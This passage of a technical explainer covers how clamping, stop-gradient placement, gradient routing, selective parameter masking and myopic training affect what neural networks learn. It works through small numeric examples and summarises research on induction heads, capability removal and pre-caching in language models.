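The sum runs over all combinations of i, j and k. Replacing the vectors with single numbers and setting each target to 1 makes it easier to follow. The loss is then ½(1 − pqr)², and the gradient of p is

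∂L/∂p = −(1 − pqr) · qr

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this gradient is about −0.01. Clamping r at 1 makes it about −0.1, and clamping both q and r at 1 makes it −0.9. Without clamping, each factor grows slowly while the others are small, so the loss barely moves at first and then falls quickly once all three have grown. With q and r clamped, the remaining gap shrinks by a constant fraction at every step, so the loss decays exponentially, with no plateau.

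The researchers also prove that the point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle point. The slope there is zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Moving a small distance ε away changes the loss by an amount proportional to ε³. With two vectors, the change would be proportional to ε², which is larger for small ε, so each additional vector makes the plateau harder to leave.

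This model does not fully justify inferring from a smooth curve that an operation has only one part. Copying a label still depends on a product of several matrices, and the gradient of each depends on the others. The model plateaus because it starts near zero, but a product whose factors start far enough from zero can improve smoothly. The copying result shows only that this operation has no long plateau from these starting weights.

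Experiments that changed the data give better support for the three-way division. Increasing the number of characters or labels delayed the phase change in ordinary training. When the researchers isolated the subcircuits with clamps, more characters slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. When they clamped only the first layer, both changes slowed learning, so that clamp alone would not have revealed the difference. The main clamping results held for five seeds, although in some of them ordinary training was as fast with 15 labels as with 10.

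A mathematical analysis in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* leads to a similar division. The paper's three pseudo-parameters, which were enough to form an induction head, control attention to the previous token, matching and output. Under simplifying assumptions, including that all weights start at zero and only these three are trained, they always emerge in the same order, with output first, matching second and previous-token attention last. The first takes time proportional to the number of item-label pairs in the sequence, and the other two take time proportional to the square of that number. If ordinary networks behave this way, a previous-token clamp provides from the start of training the component that would normally emerge last.

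The analysis may also explain why the previous-token clamp had so little effect on its own. Matching is slow to form in long sequences because an untrained first layer averages over many positions, which leaves only a weak trace of the preceding token. The Omniglot sequences had just two pairs, so the trace was probably strong enough without the clamp.

### Training with a single induction head

An experimenter can also clamp a head's output at zero throughout training, which removes the head. The researchers did this to seven of the eight heads in the second layer, leaving a different head active in each run. Every head learned the task to near-perfect accuracy on its own, but the phase change came later than with all eight. Head 3 was the fastest alone and was also the first and strongest induction head in the full network. The other heads did not keep the same order. Head 1, for instance,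 was the second to emerge in the full network but the third slowest alone.

Ablations after training were less informative. Removing any one head from the finished network had almost no effect, except for Head 3, whose removal lowered performance by about one percentage point. The other seven heads together reached about 98% without Head 3, the same as Head 3 alone, but a researcher who saw only the single-head ablations might conclude that those seven contribute nothing. Training with Head 3 and one other head was nearly as fast as training with all eight. The additional heads were unnecessary for the final solution, but they made it form sooner.

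### Clamping and progress measures

Studying formation takes less compute with a progress measure, a quantity calculated at each saved checkpoint of an ordinary training run. The researchers compared this method with the clamp. For the progress measure, they inserted a perfect induction pattern into each checkpoint and recorded the loss. For the clamp, they supplied the same pattern throughout training.

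The progress measure showed a phase change in copying, but the clamped run showed a smooth curve. In an ordinary run, copying gets little useful gradient until matching begins to work, so progress in copying partly reflects progress in matching. The clamp removes this dependence. The researchers therefore call progress measures correlational and prefer clamping as evidence about causes.

The progress measure shows when copying became good in the actual training run, so a researcher who wants to date the formation of a subcircuit in a particular model needs that measure. The clamped run shows how quickly the network could have learned copying if matching had worked from the start. Clamping also requires new training runs that use about three times as much compute per step, though the clamped networks here learned so much faster that they used less compute in total than a standard run.

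### Can a perfect clamp mislead?

A clamp supplies a perfect pattern that ordinary training may never produce. The induction heads in these networks were still imperfect at the end of training. Some clamps also make the task easier than a perfectly working real component would. The Layer 1 clamp provides the information for keys and for values in separate passes, whereas a real network adds both together in the residual stream and the second layer has to separate them. The researchers acknowledge this, and argue that a phase change under these easier conditions is even stronger evidence that the remaining steps interact. That argument doesn't apply to smooth curves, because the easier task could be what made them smooth.

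The match clamp was tested in weaker versions that moved some attention from the correct label to the incorrect one and left the other heads active. As more attention moved, the loss curve changed from a fast exponential to a slower one, and with equal attention to both labels the usual phase change returned. When the clamped head attended only to the wrong label, the curve became exponential again. The network had learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. This solution did not develop in ordinary training with more than two labels, so a clamp can lead a network to a circuit it would not otherwise form.

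One way around the problem is to use patterns that training has produced. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on invented biographies. Its ability to recall facts about individuals also appeared after a plateau. They then restarted training from the same initial weights, but replaced the model's attention patterns throughout with those of a checkpoint from the first run. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the model at that stage attended to the type of fact and neglected the person's name. Clamping attention to a perfect pattern could not have revealed this temporary setback. Most of these experiments used a single seed.

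*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) reports a similar comparison on modular addition, using a penalty that pulls attention towards a target pattern. A pattern learned by another model sped up training nearly as much as the ideal one. The supplied attention pattern doesn't seem to need to be perfect to help, at least on these tasks.

Isolating one part also removes the interaction that the researcher may want to explain. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) warns that freezing blocks of parameters to impose stages on training can obscure how value and attention parameters develop together. Clamping has the same problem, because a run with matching clamped can't show how improvements in copying affect matching.

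In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) used a milder intervention that left attention free to learn. They trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. Multiplying the attention weights at the correct positions by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying them by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. These opposite effects are good evidence that attention limits how fast the model learns this task.

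The Omniglot networks were small enough to train in about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, and the evidence from larger models is less direct. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia language models with up to 410 million parameters. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do a task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the new ability. This shows that the rest of the earlier model was nearly ready to use those patterns. But they did not train the model with the patterns in place, so the experiment is closer to a progress measure than to a clamp.

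### When fixed weights are still useful

In a one-layer model, fixing weights can have the same effect as clamping. Gopalani and Hu also froze the embeddings, the normalization before attention, and the query and key matrices at their trained values, then trained the later layers from scratch. The frozen weights fully determine the attention pattern in their model, so the pattern for each input was fixed too, and the plateau disappeared. Freezing a trained MLP instead did not remove the plateau, and they infer that a trained MLP helps little. The seed experiment suggests another possible explanation, that a trained MLP works only on inputs in the form the original attention layer produced, so it can't help until the new attention layer learns to produce that form.

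Some studies fix weights because their question is about the weights themselves. Several of the researchers behind the clamping study later returned to fixing weights in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), to test whether two strategies for labelling characters share a second layer. In the first strategy, the network looks up the character's label in the sequence, as before. In the second, it gives the label it learned for that character in training, if that label appears in the sequence.

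A network trained from scratch on data that only the lookup strategy could solve stayed on a long plateau. When Singh and colleagues fixed the second layer and output weights at values from a network that had ended up using memory, the new network learned lookup quickly. But the donor network had used lookup earlier in its training, which might have shaped its second layer, so they repeated the experiment with weights from a network whose data allowed only the memory strategy. Only weights saved between about 10 million and 32 million sequences made lookup learnable. If they had tried just that network's final checkpoint, they would have found no sign that the two strategies can share a second layer.

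## Stop-gradient and where it is placed

Clamping u in the three-weight network replaced its value and also removed the gradient that the upstream weight a would have received through c. Stop-gradient does only the second. The component keeps computing its output from its current input, while the software treats that output as a constant when it calculates derivatives:

sg(v) = v in the forward pass

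∂sg(v)/∂v = 0 in the backward pass

No ordinary function can return its input and also have a derivative of 0, because a function that returns its input has a derivative of 1. Stop-gradient is instead an instruction to the software that runs the backward pass, and the experimenter must choose which value to apply it to. In a network with a bypass, moving it one operation earlier or later can change which weights learn.

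### Three placements in the three-weight network

In ordinary training, the first gradients are 16 for c and 4 for a (8 through c and −4 through the bypass). Applying stop-gradient to the component's output, so that y = b·sg(u) + h, sets ∂L/∂u to zero. The gradients of c and of a through c both contain ∂L/∂u as a factor, so they are also zero. The total gradient of a is then −4, all of it from the bypass.

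Applying stop-gradient to the component's input instead gives u = c·sg(h), with an ordinary h in the bypass. ∂L/∂u is 16 again and c learns as usual, but a still gets a gradient of only −4. With sg(h) on both routes, c gets a gradient of 16 and a gets none.

The gradient of b is −2 in every case because it depends only on the error and the value of u. The table also shows the final weights, using the same training settings as the earlier runs.

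| Intervention | First gradient of c | First gradient of a | Final a | Final b | Final c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 | about 1.1 | about −4.0 | about −0.4 |
| c frozen | not used | 4 | about −2.2 | about −4.8 | 0.5 |
| Stop-gradient on u | 0 | −4 | about 3.9 | about −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stop-gradient on h, component's input only | 16 | −4 | about 1.2 | about −4.0 | about −0.4 |
| Stop-gradient on h, both routes | 16 | 0 | 1 | about −4.0 | about −0.5 |

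Freezing c and stopping the gradient at its output both hold c at 0.5, and the first prediction is −1 either way. But the gradient of a is 4 with c frozen and −4 with the stop-gradient, so gradient descent lowers a in the first case and raises it in the second.

The finished networks also respond differently when c is set to zero. In the network trained with c frozen, the prediction moves from 3 to −2.2. In the one trained with the stop-gradient, it moves only from 3 to 3.9, because a grew through the bypass while b shrank towards zero, reducing the component's contribution from −2 to about −0.9. A researcher would therefore conclude that the network depends heavily on the untrained component if they had frozen c, and much less if they had used the stop-gradient.

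The stop-gradient at the component's input also gives a gradient of −4 for a, but training ends close to the ordinary solution because c still learns. The gradient for c is four times as large as the gradient for a, so c removes most of the error before a has moved far. The direction of a weight's first step therefore does not reliably predict where training ends.

### Routes around the component

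In a network without a bypass, a stop-gradient at a component's output ends all learning upstream of it. The PyTorch forum thread *No_grad vs detach* discusses such a network, a chain of three operations with `detach` after the second, where only the third can learn. According to a reply in the thread, running the second operation inside a `torch.no_grad()` block instead is quite similar. With `detach`, PyTorch stores what it would need to differentiate the second operation and later discards it, whereas with `no_grad` it never stores this information.

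A transformer layer has a bypass, so the placement matters more. In the table, F is again a component that adds its output to the residual stream, J is its Jacobian, and g is ∂L/∂h_next.

| Layer | Weights of F | Gradient at h |
|---|---|---|
| h + F(h) | learn | g + Jᵀ · g |
| h + sg(F(h)) | do not learn | g |
| h + F(sg(h)) | learn | g |
| sg(h) + F(sg(h)) | learn | 0 |

In the second and third rows, upstream weights lose the term Jᵀ · g, which measures how F would respond if they changed their output. They still receive g, so they continue to learn whatever later layers can use directly from the stream. A head upstream of F may therefore develop in such a run even if F normally supplies part of its learning signal. Only the last row cuts upstream weights off from everything downstream, provided that the experimenter applies it at every token position. (Myopic training blocks the gradient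 between positions and leaves it intact within each one.)

An experimenter can also apply stop-gradient to just one input of an attention head, because the head reads the residual stream separately for its queries, keys and values. In the induction circuit, for example, stop-gradient could apply only where the induction head reads its keys. The key matrix would still learn to use what the previous-token head writes, but the previous-token head would no longer receive gradient through those keys. Freezing the key matrix instead would stop the matrix from learning but still let gradient pass through it to the previous-token head.

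### When stop-gradient and freezing coincide

Stopping the gradient at a component's output and freezing its weights differ only in the signal that goes upstream through the component. If nothing upstream is trainable, the signal has nothing to change and the two interventions train the rest of the network identically. In the three-weight network, this happens if a is fixed. In practice, it usually happens at the first layer. (It also requires that the optimizer leaves a weight with a zero gradient alone, which not every optimizer does.)

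MoCo v3, a method for training image models without labels, is a well-known case. Chen, Xie and He (2021) used it in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* to train vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches. A layer called the patch projection turns each patch into a vector. During training, the model receives two crops of each image and learns to give them similar outputs that differ from its outputs for other images.

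Training was unstable, with sudden dips in accuracy. Chen and his co-authors compared the gradients of all layers and saw that a gradient spike came before each dip. The spike appeared first in the patch projection and reached the last layers tens of steps later. They therefore froze the patch projection at its random starting values, and they note that placing a stop-gradient right after this layer is an easy way to freeze it.

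The published code freezes the patch projection instead. In Facebook's *vits.py*, the option `stop_grad_conv1` sets `requires_grad` to false for the projection's weights and biases rather than calling `detach`. Either method works, because only the pixels lie upstream of the projection. The model next adds a learned vector, the class token, to the sequence of patches, so detaching the whole sequence after that point would have stopped the class token from learning too.

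Keeping the projection fixed raised accuracy by 0.4, 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points at three increasing learning rates, measured with a linear classifier on top of the trained model. It also raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.3 points in three other self-supervised methods. Chen and colleagues explain that a random projection is good enough here because a patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colours contains 768 numbers and the projection's output also has 768, so a random matrix can preserve all the information.

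That explanation suggests the result might not carry over to narrower models. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that a learned projection performed better in the much smaller ViT-Tiny, and says this is because stability is not the main problem in small networks. The standard ViT-Tiny also represents each patch with only 192 numbers, so a random projection probably discards information that a learned one would keep.

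The spikes appeared first in the patch projection, but their order is weak evidence about what causes the instability. Chen and colleagues doubt that this layer is the root cause, because training still becomes unstable at high learning rates when the projection is held fixed. They think that the problem involves all layers and that the first layer is the easiest to treat separately. In circuits too, the component that changes first need not be the one that drives the others.

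### An update that follows no single loss

Freezing c leaves an ordinary optimization problem with one fewer variable. The other weights still follow the gradient of the loss, so the loss falls at every step if the learning rate is small enough. With stop-gradient, the loss may not fall at every step, however small the learning rate is.

In the run with stop-gradient on u, the first step moves a from 1 to 1.04 and b from −4 to −3.98. The prediction falls from −1 to about −1.03, away from the target of 3, and the loss rises from 8 to about 8.12. The true gradient of a is 4, so the change in a adds about 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 to the loss, while the change in b removes only about 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. A smaller learning rate would shrink both amounts equally, so the loss would still rise. It keeps rising for 18 steps, to about 9.3, before a is large enough for the bypass to dominate.

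It might still be possible that the weights descend some other loss. There is a standard test for this. If G_a and G_b are the gradients of one smooth function, then G_a must change with b at the same rate as G_b changes with a. With stop-gradient on u and x = 1,

G_a = y − t

G_b = (y − t) · c · a

where y = a · (1 + b·c). At the starting weights, the two rates are

∂G_a/∂b = c · a = 0.5

∂G_b/∂a = c · a · (1 + b·c) + (y − t) · c = −0.5 − 2 = −2.5

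The two rates are different, so no smooth function has these gradients. With c frozen, G_a is (y − t) · (1 + b·c) instead, and both rates are −2.5.

Each step does follow the gradient of a loss that holds u constant at its current value, so the loss changes whenever u does. In the first step, the loss is ½(0.5b + a − 3)². That step changes u to 0.52, so the second step follows the gradient of a slightly different loss.

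Some placements avoid this. Applying stop-gradient to h on both routes has the same effect as freezing a, and b and c then follow the gradient of the ordinary loss. When a stop-gradient does change the rule, that change may cause slow learning or a high final loss. A second run with the component frozen helps to test this, because the component's weights stay constant in both runs and only the upstream signal differs.

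### Blocking gradients for some of the data

An experimenter can also apply stop-gradient to some training examples and not to others. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed this into a general method for controlling where in a network each kind of data has its effect. They treat the network as a graph and assign a number α to every connection, which can differ between examples. The backward pass then uses

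∂̃L/∂̃v = Σ α_(v,u) · ∂̃L/∂̃u · ∂u/∂v

The sum runs over all nodes u that take v as an input, and the tilde marks a derivative that the method modifies. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, and setting an α to 0 puts a stop-gradient on that connection. The three placements in the three-weight network set α to 0 on the connection from u to y, on the connection from h to u, and on both connections that leave h, respectively. In code, the method multiplies an activation by a mask and adds the detached activation multiplied by one minus the mask. The two terms add up to the original activation, but only the first carries a gradient.

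One experiment tested whether blocking gradients is enough to keep information out of part of a network. The researchers trained an autoencoder to compress images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstruct the images from it. Gradients from images of 0 to 4 could reach only the top half of the code, and gradients from images of 5 to 9 only the bottom half. To see what the bottom half contained, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all digits from that half alone, without letting its gradients affect the code.

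| Training of the autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradients and penalties on the code | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Stop-gradients, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Stop-gradients, no penalties, one decoder per group of digits | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Penalties, no stop-gradients | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither, trained on 5–9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The split appeared only when the researchers combined stop-gradients with penalties on large values in the code and on correlations between its halves. Further tests showed that the correlation penalty helped but wasn't necessary. Stop-gradients were not enough by themselves because, as the last row shows, an autoencoder that had never seen the digits 0 to 4 could still represent them, since digits share strokes. A component can therefore still learn something useful for certain data when the gradient from those data is blocked.

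Conversely, an intervention on a few examples affected many others. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient to all but one coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18 wherever the next word was "California". After training, that coordinate was most closely aligned with "California", but "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" also ranked near the top, although the researchers had not treated those words specially.

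This effect is called absorption. Blocking gradients makes a feature develop in one part of the network. Because stop-gradient doesn't change the forward pass, the feature also contributes to predictions on related text. This reduces the error there and leaves little gradient for other parts of the network to learn the same thing. A comparison with a method called DEMix supports this account. DEMix sends different data through separate modules, so a feature in one module cannot help with data that go to the other, and absorption did not occur with it.

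The researchers mainly wanted to remove capabilities. They added neurons to a small model, routed the learning from stories about trees and forests to these neurons, and deleted them after training. To route the learning, they used values of α as low as −0.75 in the original neurons, which reverses the gradient instead of stopping it. A control model with the same added neurons but no routing barely changed when they deleted the neurons, so the routing must have concentrated the knowledge there. The routed model also became worse at other stories, in proportion to how much data they had routed.

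Researchers routed 20 words related to virology to chosen neurons in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on general text, so the immediate damage was not selective. It became selective after a short period of retraining on general text and then on two biology examples, which left the loss 0.18 higher on biology papers and 0.03 higher on general text.

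They also suspect that routing creates a conflict in which the original neurons learn to make the routed words less likely while the added neurons learn to make them more likely. This is possible because the two groups of neurons no longer follow a common loss. Their preliminary measurements suggest that the conflict doesn't explain the removal results, and they describe the learning dynamics as an open question.

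### Masking activation gradients or parameter gradients

Gradient Routing usually places its masks on activations, but its definition also allows masks on the connections that leave the weights. Cloud and colleagues point out that this second option amounts to choosing a separate learning rate for every weight and every example. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) use it in *Beyond Data Filtering*, where they call their method selective gradient masking and argue that it disturbs training less than masks on activations do and confines learning more strictly.

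A single neuron in an MLP is enough to show why. An MLP has two weight matrices. The first computes the neurons' activations from the residual stream, and the second, often called the down-projection, turns the activations into an output. Each neuron therefore has a vector of incoming weights, w_in, from the first matrix and a vector of outgoing weights, w_out, from the second. Leaving out biases and normalization, the neuron's activation m and the layer's output are

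m = φ(w_in · h)

h_next = h + w_out · m + (contributions of the other neurons)

where φ is a nonlinear function. Let g again be the gradient at h_next, and φ′ the slope of φ at the neuron's input. The backward pass computes four quantities for this neuron:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Gradient of the outgoing weights w_out | g · m |
| Activation gradient at m | w_out · g |
| Gradient of the incoming weights w_in | (w_out · g) · φ′ · h |
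| Signal to h through this neuron | (w_out · g) · φ′ · w_in |

A stop-gradient on m sets the second row to zero. The third and fourth rows contain the second as a factor, so they become zero too. The first row, the gradient for the outgoing weights, depends only on g and the value of m, and stop-gradient changes neither. The outgoing weights therefore continue to learn from the data that the experimenter meant to block. So does the MLP's output bias, since its gradient is g.

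The three-weight network is an MLP of this kind with one neuron and no nonlinearity, in which c is the incoming weight and b the outgoing one. The first training step gives:

| | Gradient of b (outgoing) | Gradient of c (incoming) | Gradient of a (upstream) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −2 | 16 | 4 |
| Activation gradient masked at u | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Parameter gradients of b and c masked | 0 | 0 | 4 |

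Activation masking lets b learn and reverses the direction in which a moves. Parameter masking stops both of the neuron's weights from learning and leaves the signal to a unchanged. On the examples it applies to, parameter masking works like freezing, assuming the optimizer doesn't change a weight when its gradient is zero.

Similarly, masking the gradient at an attention head's result, before the output matrix, stops the query, key and value matrices from learning, while the output matrix continues to learn. Masking after the output matrix would stop all four. For a single neuron, masking after the second matrix is harder because standard code multiplies all activations by that matrix in one operation, without computing each neuron's contribution separately.

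If a neuron already responds to a type of text, changing only its outgoing weights is enough to make it produce a new prediction for that text. So if a layer takes on a new function after its neurons are detached, that doesn't necessarily show that the function arose elsewhere.

### Measured trade-offs

Shilov and colleagues assign a small set of neurons and one attention head in each layer to the knowledge they want to remove. When the model trains on text labelled as containing that knowledge, they compute all the gradients, then set those of the general weights to zero before the optimizer step. On some of the remaining text, they switch off the assigned weights in the forward pass so that the model learns to work without them. Training on unlabelled text updates all the weights. After training, they set the assigned weights to zero.

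They first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its knowledge of Spanish. Parameter masking gave a lower loss on English and a higher loss on Spanish than activation masking, whatever share of the Spanish text they left unlabelled. Its loss on English was higher than that of a model trained without the labelled Spanish.

The second experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. A model trained on filtered data reached the activation-masked model's final losses on biology and general text after about 20% of its training. The parameter-masked model was much more efficient. An ordinary model would have needed only about 5% less compute to match its loss on general text, but 38% less to match its loss on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which overlap with biology.

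This comparison does not isolate the difference between activation and parameter masking. Shilov and his co-authors applied activation masks only in some layers, as in the earlier work, but parameter masks in all of them. They also assigned the same number of neurons and heads in both methods, although the earlier researchers had warned that Gradient Routing is sensitive to such settings. Masking fewer layers should disturb training less, yet activation masking still did heavy damage, which suggests that blocking the backward signal is harmful. Applying activation masks in every layer would have been a better test.

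The evidence on outgoing weights is clearer. In one variant, the researchers kept parameter masking in every layer but let the down-projections and attention output matrices learn from the biology text. The final loss on other topics improved, but for any given loss on those topics, the model retained more biology than models trained with full masking or on filtered data. Backpropagation was intact under both full and partial masking, so the difference between those two must come from what the outgoing weights learned.

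The fully masked model was poor at biology even before the researchers deleted anything. An ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 85% less compute. This figure was 30% in a version that let the down-projections and embeddings learn from biology text, and it rose to 88% after deletion. That version also had 256 assigned neurons per layer instead of 64, so the extra capacity may explain part of the improvement. In both versions, the general weights took part in every forward pass on biology text. Failure to learn under a mask can therefore mean that too few weights were being trained, even when those weights can use the rest of the network.

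The researchers also ran both languages through a finished bilingual model without the mask and compared the size of the gradients relative to the weights. Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients than English text in the assigned weights, but the two languages differed only slightly in the general weights. This fits the idea of absorption and suggests that masking gradients on part of the data can influence where the model learns from other data. If an experimenter masks a component early in training and releases it later, a circuit may no longer be able to form the way it originally would have.

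Both sets of experiments used small models trained from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied parameter masking to much larger pretrained models, including one with 35 billion parameters. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel MLPs, called experts. The researchers added new experts. Text about hazardous subjects trained the new experts and the router, while general text trained the original experts and the router. They froze attention, the embeddings and all other shared weights, which would otherwise have learned from both kinds of text.

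Removing the new experts from the 35-billion-parameter model lowered its score on a test of hazardous biology knowledge by 48.4 percentage points and changed its score on a general knowledge test by less than 3. The full method also adds losses for the router and weakens some original experts before training, so these figures do not measure the effect of the gradient masks alone. They do show that one model can combine freezing, for weights that no data should change, with masking, for weights that only some data should change.

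## Stop-gradient experiments on why features form

A language model predicts one token at a time, but its internal vectors at one position often contain information about tokens further ahead. Researchers have found this information with linear probes, which are simple models trained to predict a quantity directly from a vector. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) used stop-gradient between token positions to test two hypotheses about how the information gets there.

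Under the pre-caching hypothesis, training leads the model to compute features at one position that don't help it predict the next token but reduce the loss at later positions. For instance, a model reading a multiplication problem might start computing the product several tokens before it has to write the first digit. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful at later positions, which reuse them.

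A trained model could look the same under either hypothesis. The hypotheses differ in which part of the gradient produced the feature, so testing them requires intervening during training.

### Myopic training

Attention is the only route between token positions in a transformer. The loss at position j can therefore send a gradient to the vectors at an earlier position i only by way of attention. If L_j is the loss at position j and θ_i stands for the weights as used at position i, the full gradient is a sum over pairs of positions:

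∇L = Σ_i Σ_(j≥i) ∇_θi L_j

The model uses the same weights at every position, so all these terms add up to one update. Myopic training keeps the terms with j = i and drops those with j > i. The forward pass stays the same, so later positions can still use everything computed at earlier ones.

A network with two positions and a single weight w shows the effect:

h_1 = w·x_1 and h_2 = w·x_2

y_1 = h_1 and y_2 = h_1 + h_2

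L = ½(y_1 − t_1)² + ½(y_2 − t_2)²

The h_1 in y_2 stands in for attention. With x_1 = 1, x_2 = 2, w = 1, t_1 = 0 and t_2 = 5, the predictions are y_1 = 1, which is too high, and y_2 = 3, which is too low. The gradient with respect to w has three parts: 1 from the first loss, −2 from the second loss through h_1, and −4 from the second loss through h_2. Ordinary training uses the total, −5, while myopic training drops the −2 and uses −3.

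With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate, ordinary training ends at w = 1.5 and myopic training ends at about 1.43. The myopic solution has a lower loss at the first position (1.02 against 1.13) but a higher loss at the second (0.26 against 0.13). Its total loss is about 0.03 higher.

Wu and colleagues call this difference the myopia gap and define it as the lowest loss that any myopic solution can reach minus the lowest loss that any weights can reach. A solution is myopic if no other weights would give a lower loss at the present positions while everything computed at earlier positions stays fixed. They prove that myopic gradient descent converges to such a solution if the loss is strongly convex and smooth and depends more on the weights' present use than on their past use. A real transformer's loss isn't convex, so the proof supports the definition but doesn't guarantee that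 a particular training run will reach a myopic solution. They estimate the gap by training one model with myopic gradient descent and another with ordinary gradient descent, then comparing the losses.

Researchers can also stop gradients between layers. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) divides the layers into blocks, applies stop-gradient to the input of every block after the first, and trains each block on its own loss. Gradients from later tokens still reach earlier ones through attention within a block, but a previous-token head in one block would get no gradient from an induction head in the next.

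### A task that requires pre-caching

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which pre-caching should be the only good strategy. At each position n the model receives a random number x_n and a random bit z_n, which is 1 with probability p. It has to output

y_n = z_n · [sin(10·x_(n−1)) + … + sin(10·x_(n−10))] + (1 − z_n) · x_n

If the bit is 0, the model only has to copy its current input. If the bit is 1, it needs the sines of the ten previous inputs. The efficient solution is to compute one sine at each position in the first layer and add up the previous ten in the second. But the sine of the current input never helps with the current output, so only the losses at later positions favor computing it.

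The models had two layers and trained on 30 million sequences of 64 positions. The table shows the loss divided by p because the sum of sines matters in only a fraction p of cases.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

At p = 1, the myopic model scored 1.26, the same as a model that always outputs zero. At p = 0.01, the ordinary model still learned to compute the sines, even though about 90% of them are never needed.

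Linear probes confirmed the mechanism. In the ordinary models, the vector at position n contained sin(10·x_n) after the first layer and the sines of earlier inputs only after the second. The probes could not have computed the sine from x_n, because x_n and sin(10·x_n) are almost linearly uncorrelated.

These results are convincing evidence that later losses can create a feature. They don't show that the task is impossible without pre-caching, although the paper suggests this at one point. A myopic model could collect the ten raw inputs and compute all the sines in its last layer, but that layer would need far more capacity. Individual neurons in the myopic models suggest that these models do a crude version of this, and a much wider model might succeed.

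A second experiment tested multiplication with a transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2. On products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number, the ordinary model got 99% right and the myopic model 26%. The researchers then limited both factors to five digits and padded them with zeros to either five or ten digits. The extra zeros made the ordinary model more accurate, probably because it used those positions for intermediate steps. The myopic model's accuracy fell, from 39% to 5% on the longest products. Wu and colleagues note that longer inputs also make it harder for attention to find the right digits, so this decline has more than one possible cause. The ordinary model's result is more informative because it improved despite that difficulty.

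### Myopic language models

The results were different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the same 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from random weights on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each. They used cross-entropy, the standard loss for next-token prediction.

| Model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Local myopic | 3.26 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

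The myopia gap is 0.12. Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets about 94% of that benefit, even though no gradient from later losses flowed back through attention to its earlier positions. Most of the information GPT-2 uses from earlier positions therefore seems to be breadcrumbs. On longer texts, the myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the very start of the sequence but soon fell behind, the same pattern as in the two-position network.

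The local myopic model measures only how much next-token accuracy the ordinary model gives up to help predict later tokens. The researchers froze the trained ordinary model and used it to supply the hidden states (the residual stream vectors) of all earlier positions. They then trained a new model to read those states and predict only the next token. It gained just 0.02, so the ordinary model apparently gives up little accuracy. This doesn't show how much pre-caching the ordinary model does, because a model with spare capacity can compute features for later tokens without making its next-token prediction worse.

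To find out whether larger models pre-cache more, Wu and colleagues trained eight Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, both ways on 10 million sequences each. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. But these runs started from the published checkpoints, which ordinary training had produced, because 10 million short sequences are too few to train the larger models from scratch.

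Any pre-cached features therefore already existed when the myopic runs began. The runs test how well a model keeps its performance once gradients from later losses no longer flow back through attention, so they bear on whether features persist rather than why they form. A feature could need those gradients to form and then survive without them, or it could decay in the fine-tuned model even though a myopic model trained from scratch would have learned a good substitute.

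The largest model also trained on batches of 64 sequences and the smallest on batches of 512, so the largest made about 156,000 updates and the smallest about 19,500. The smallest model's learning rate was five times as high. Some of the growth in the gap might come from these differences.

### Direct, pre-cached and shared gradients

Myopic training removes one source of signal but doesn't show where the remaining features come from. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) go further by tracking individual features. They call a feature useless for next-token prediction if an optimal predictor doesn't need it.

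They choose one position i and one layer, and compute the gradient of every loss twice, once normally and once with stop-gradient on the residual stream vector at that point. If L^sg is the loss with the stop-gradient in place, the three parts are

direct = ∇L_i − ∇L_i^sg

pre-cached = Σ_(j>i) (∇L_j − ∇L_j^sg)

shared = Σ_j ∇L_j^sg

The direct part comes from the prediction made at position i, and the pre-cached part comes from predictions at later positions that use the chosen vector. Both pass through that vector. The shared part is everything that doesn't pass through it. The three parts always add up to the full gradient. In the two-position network, with h_1 as the chosen vector, the direct part is 1, the pre-cached part is −2 and the shared part is −4.

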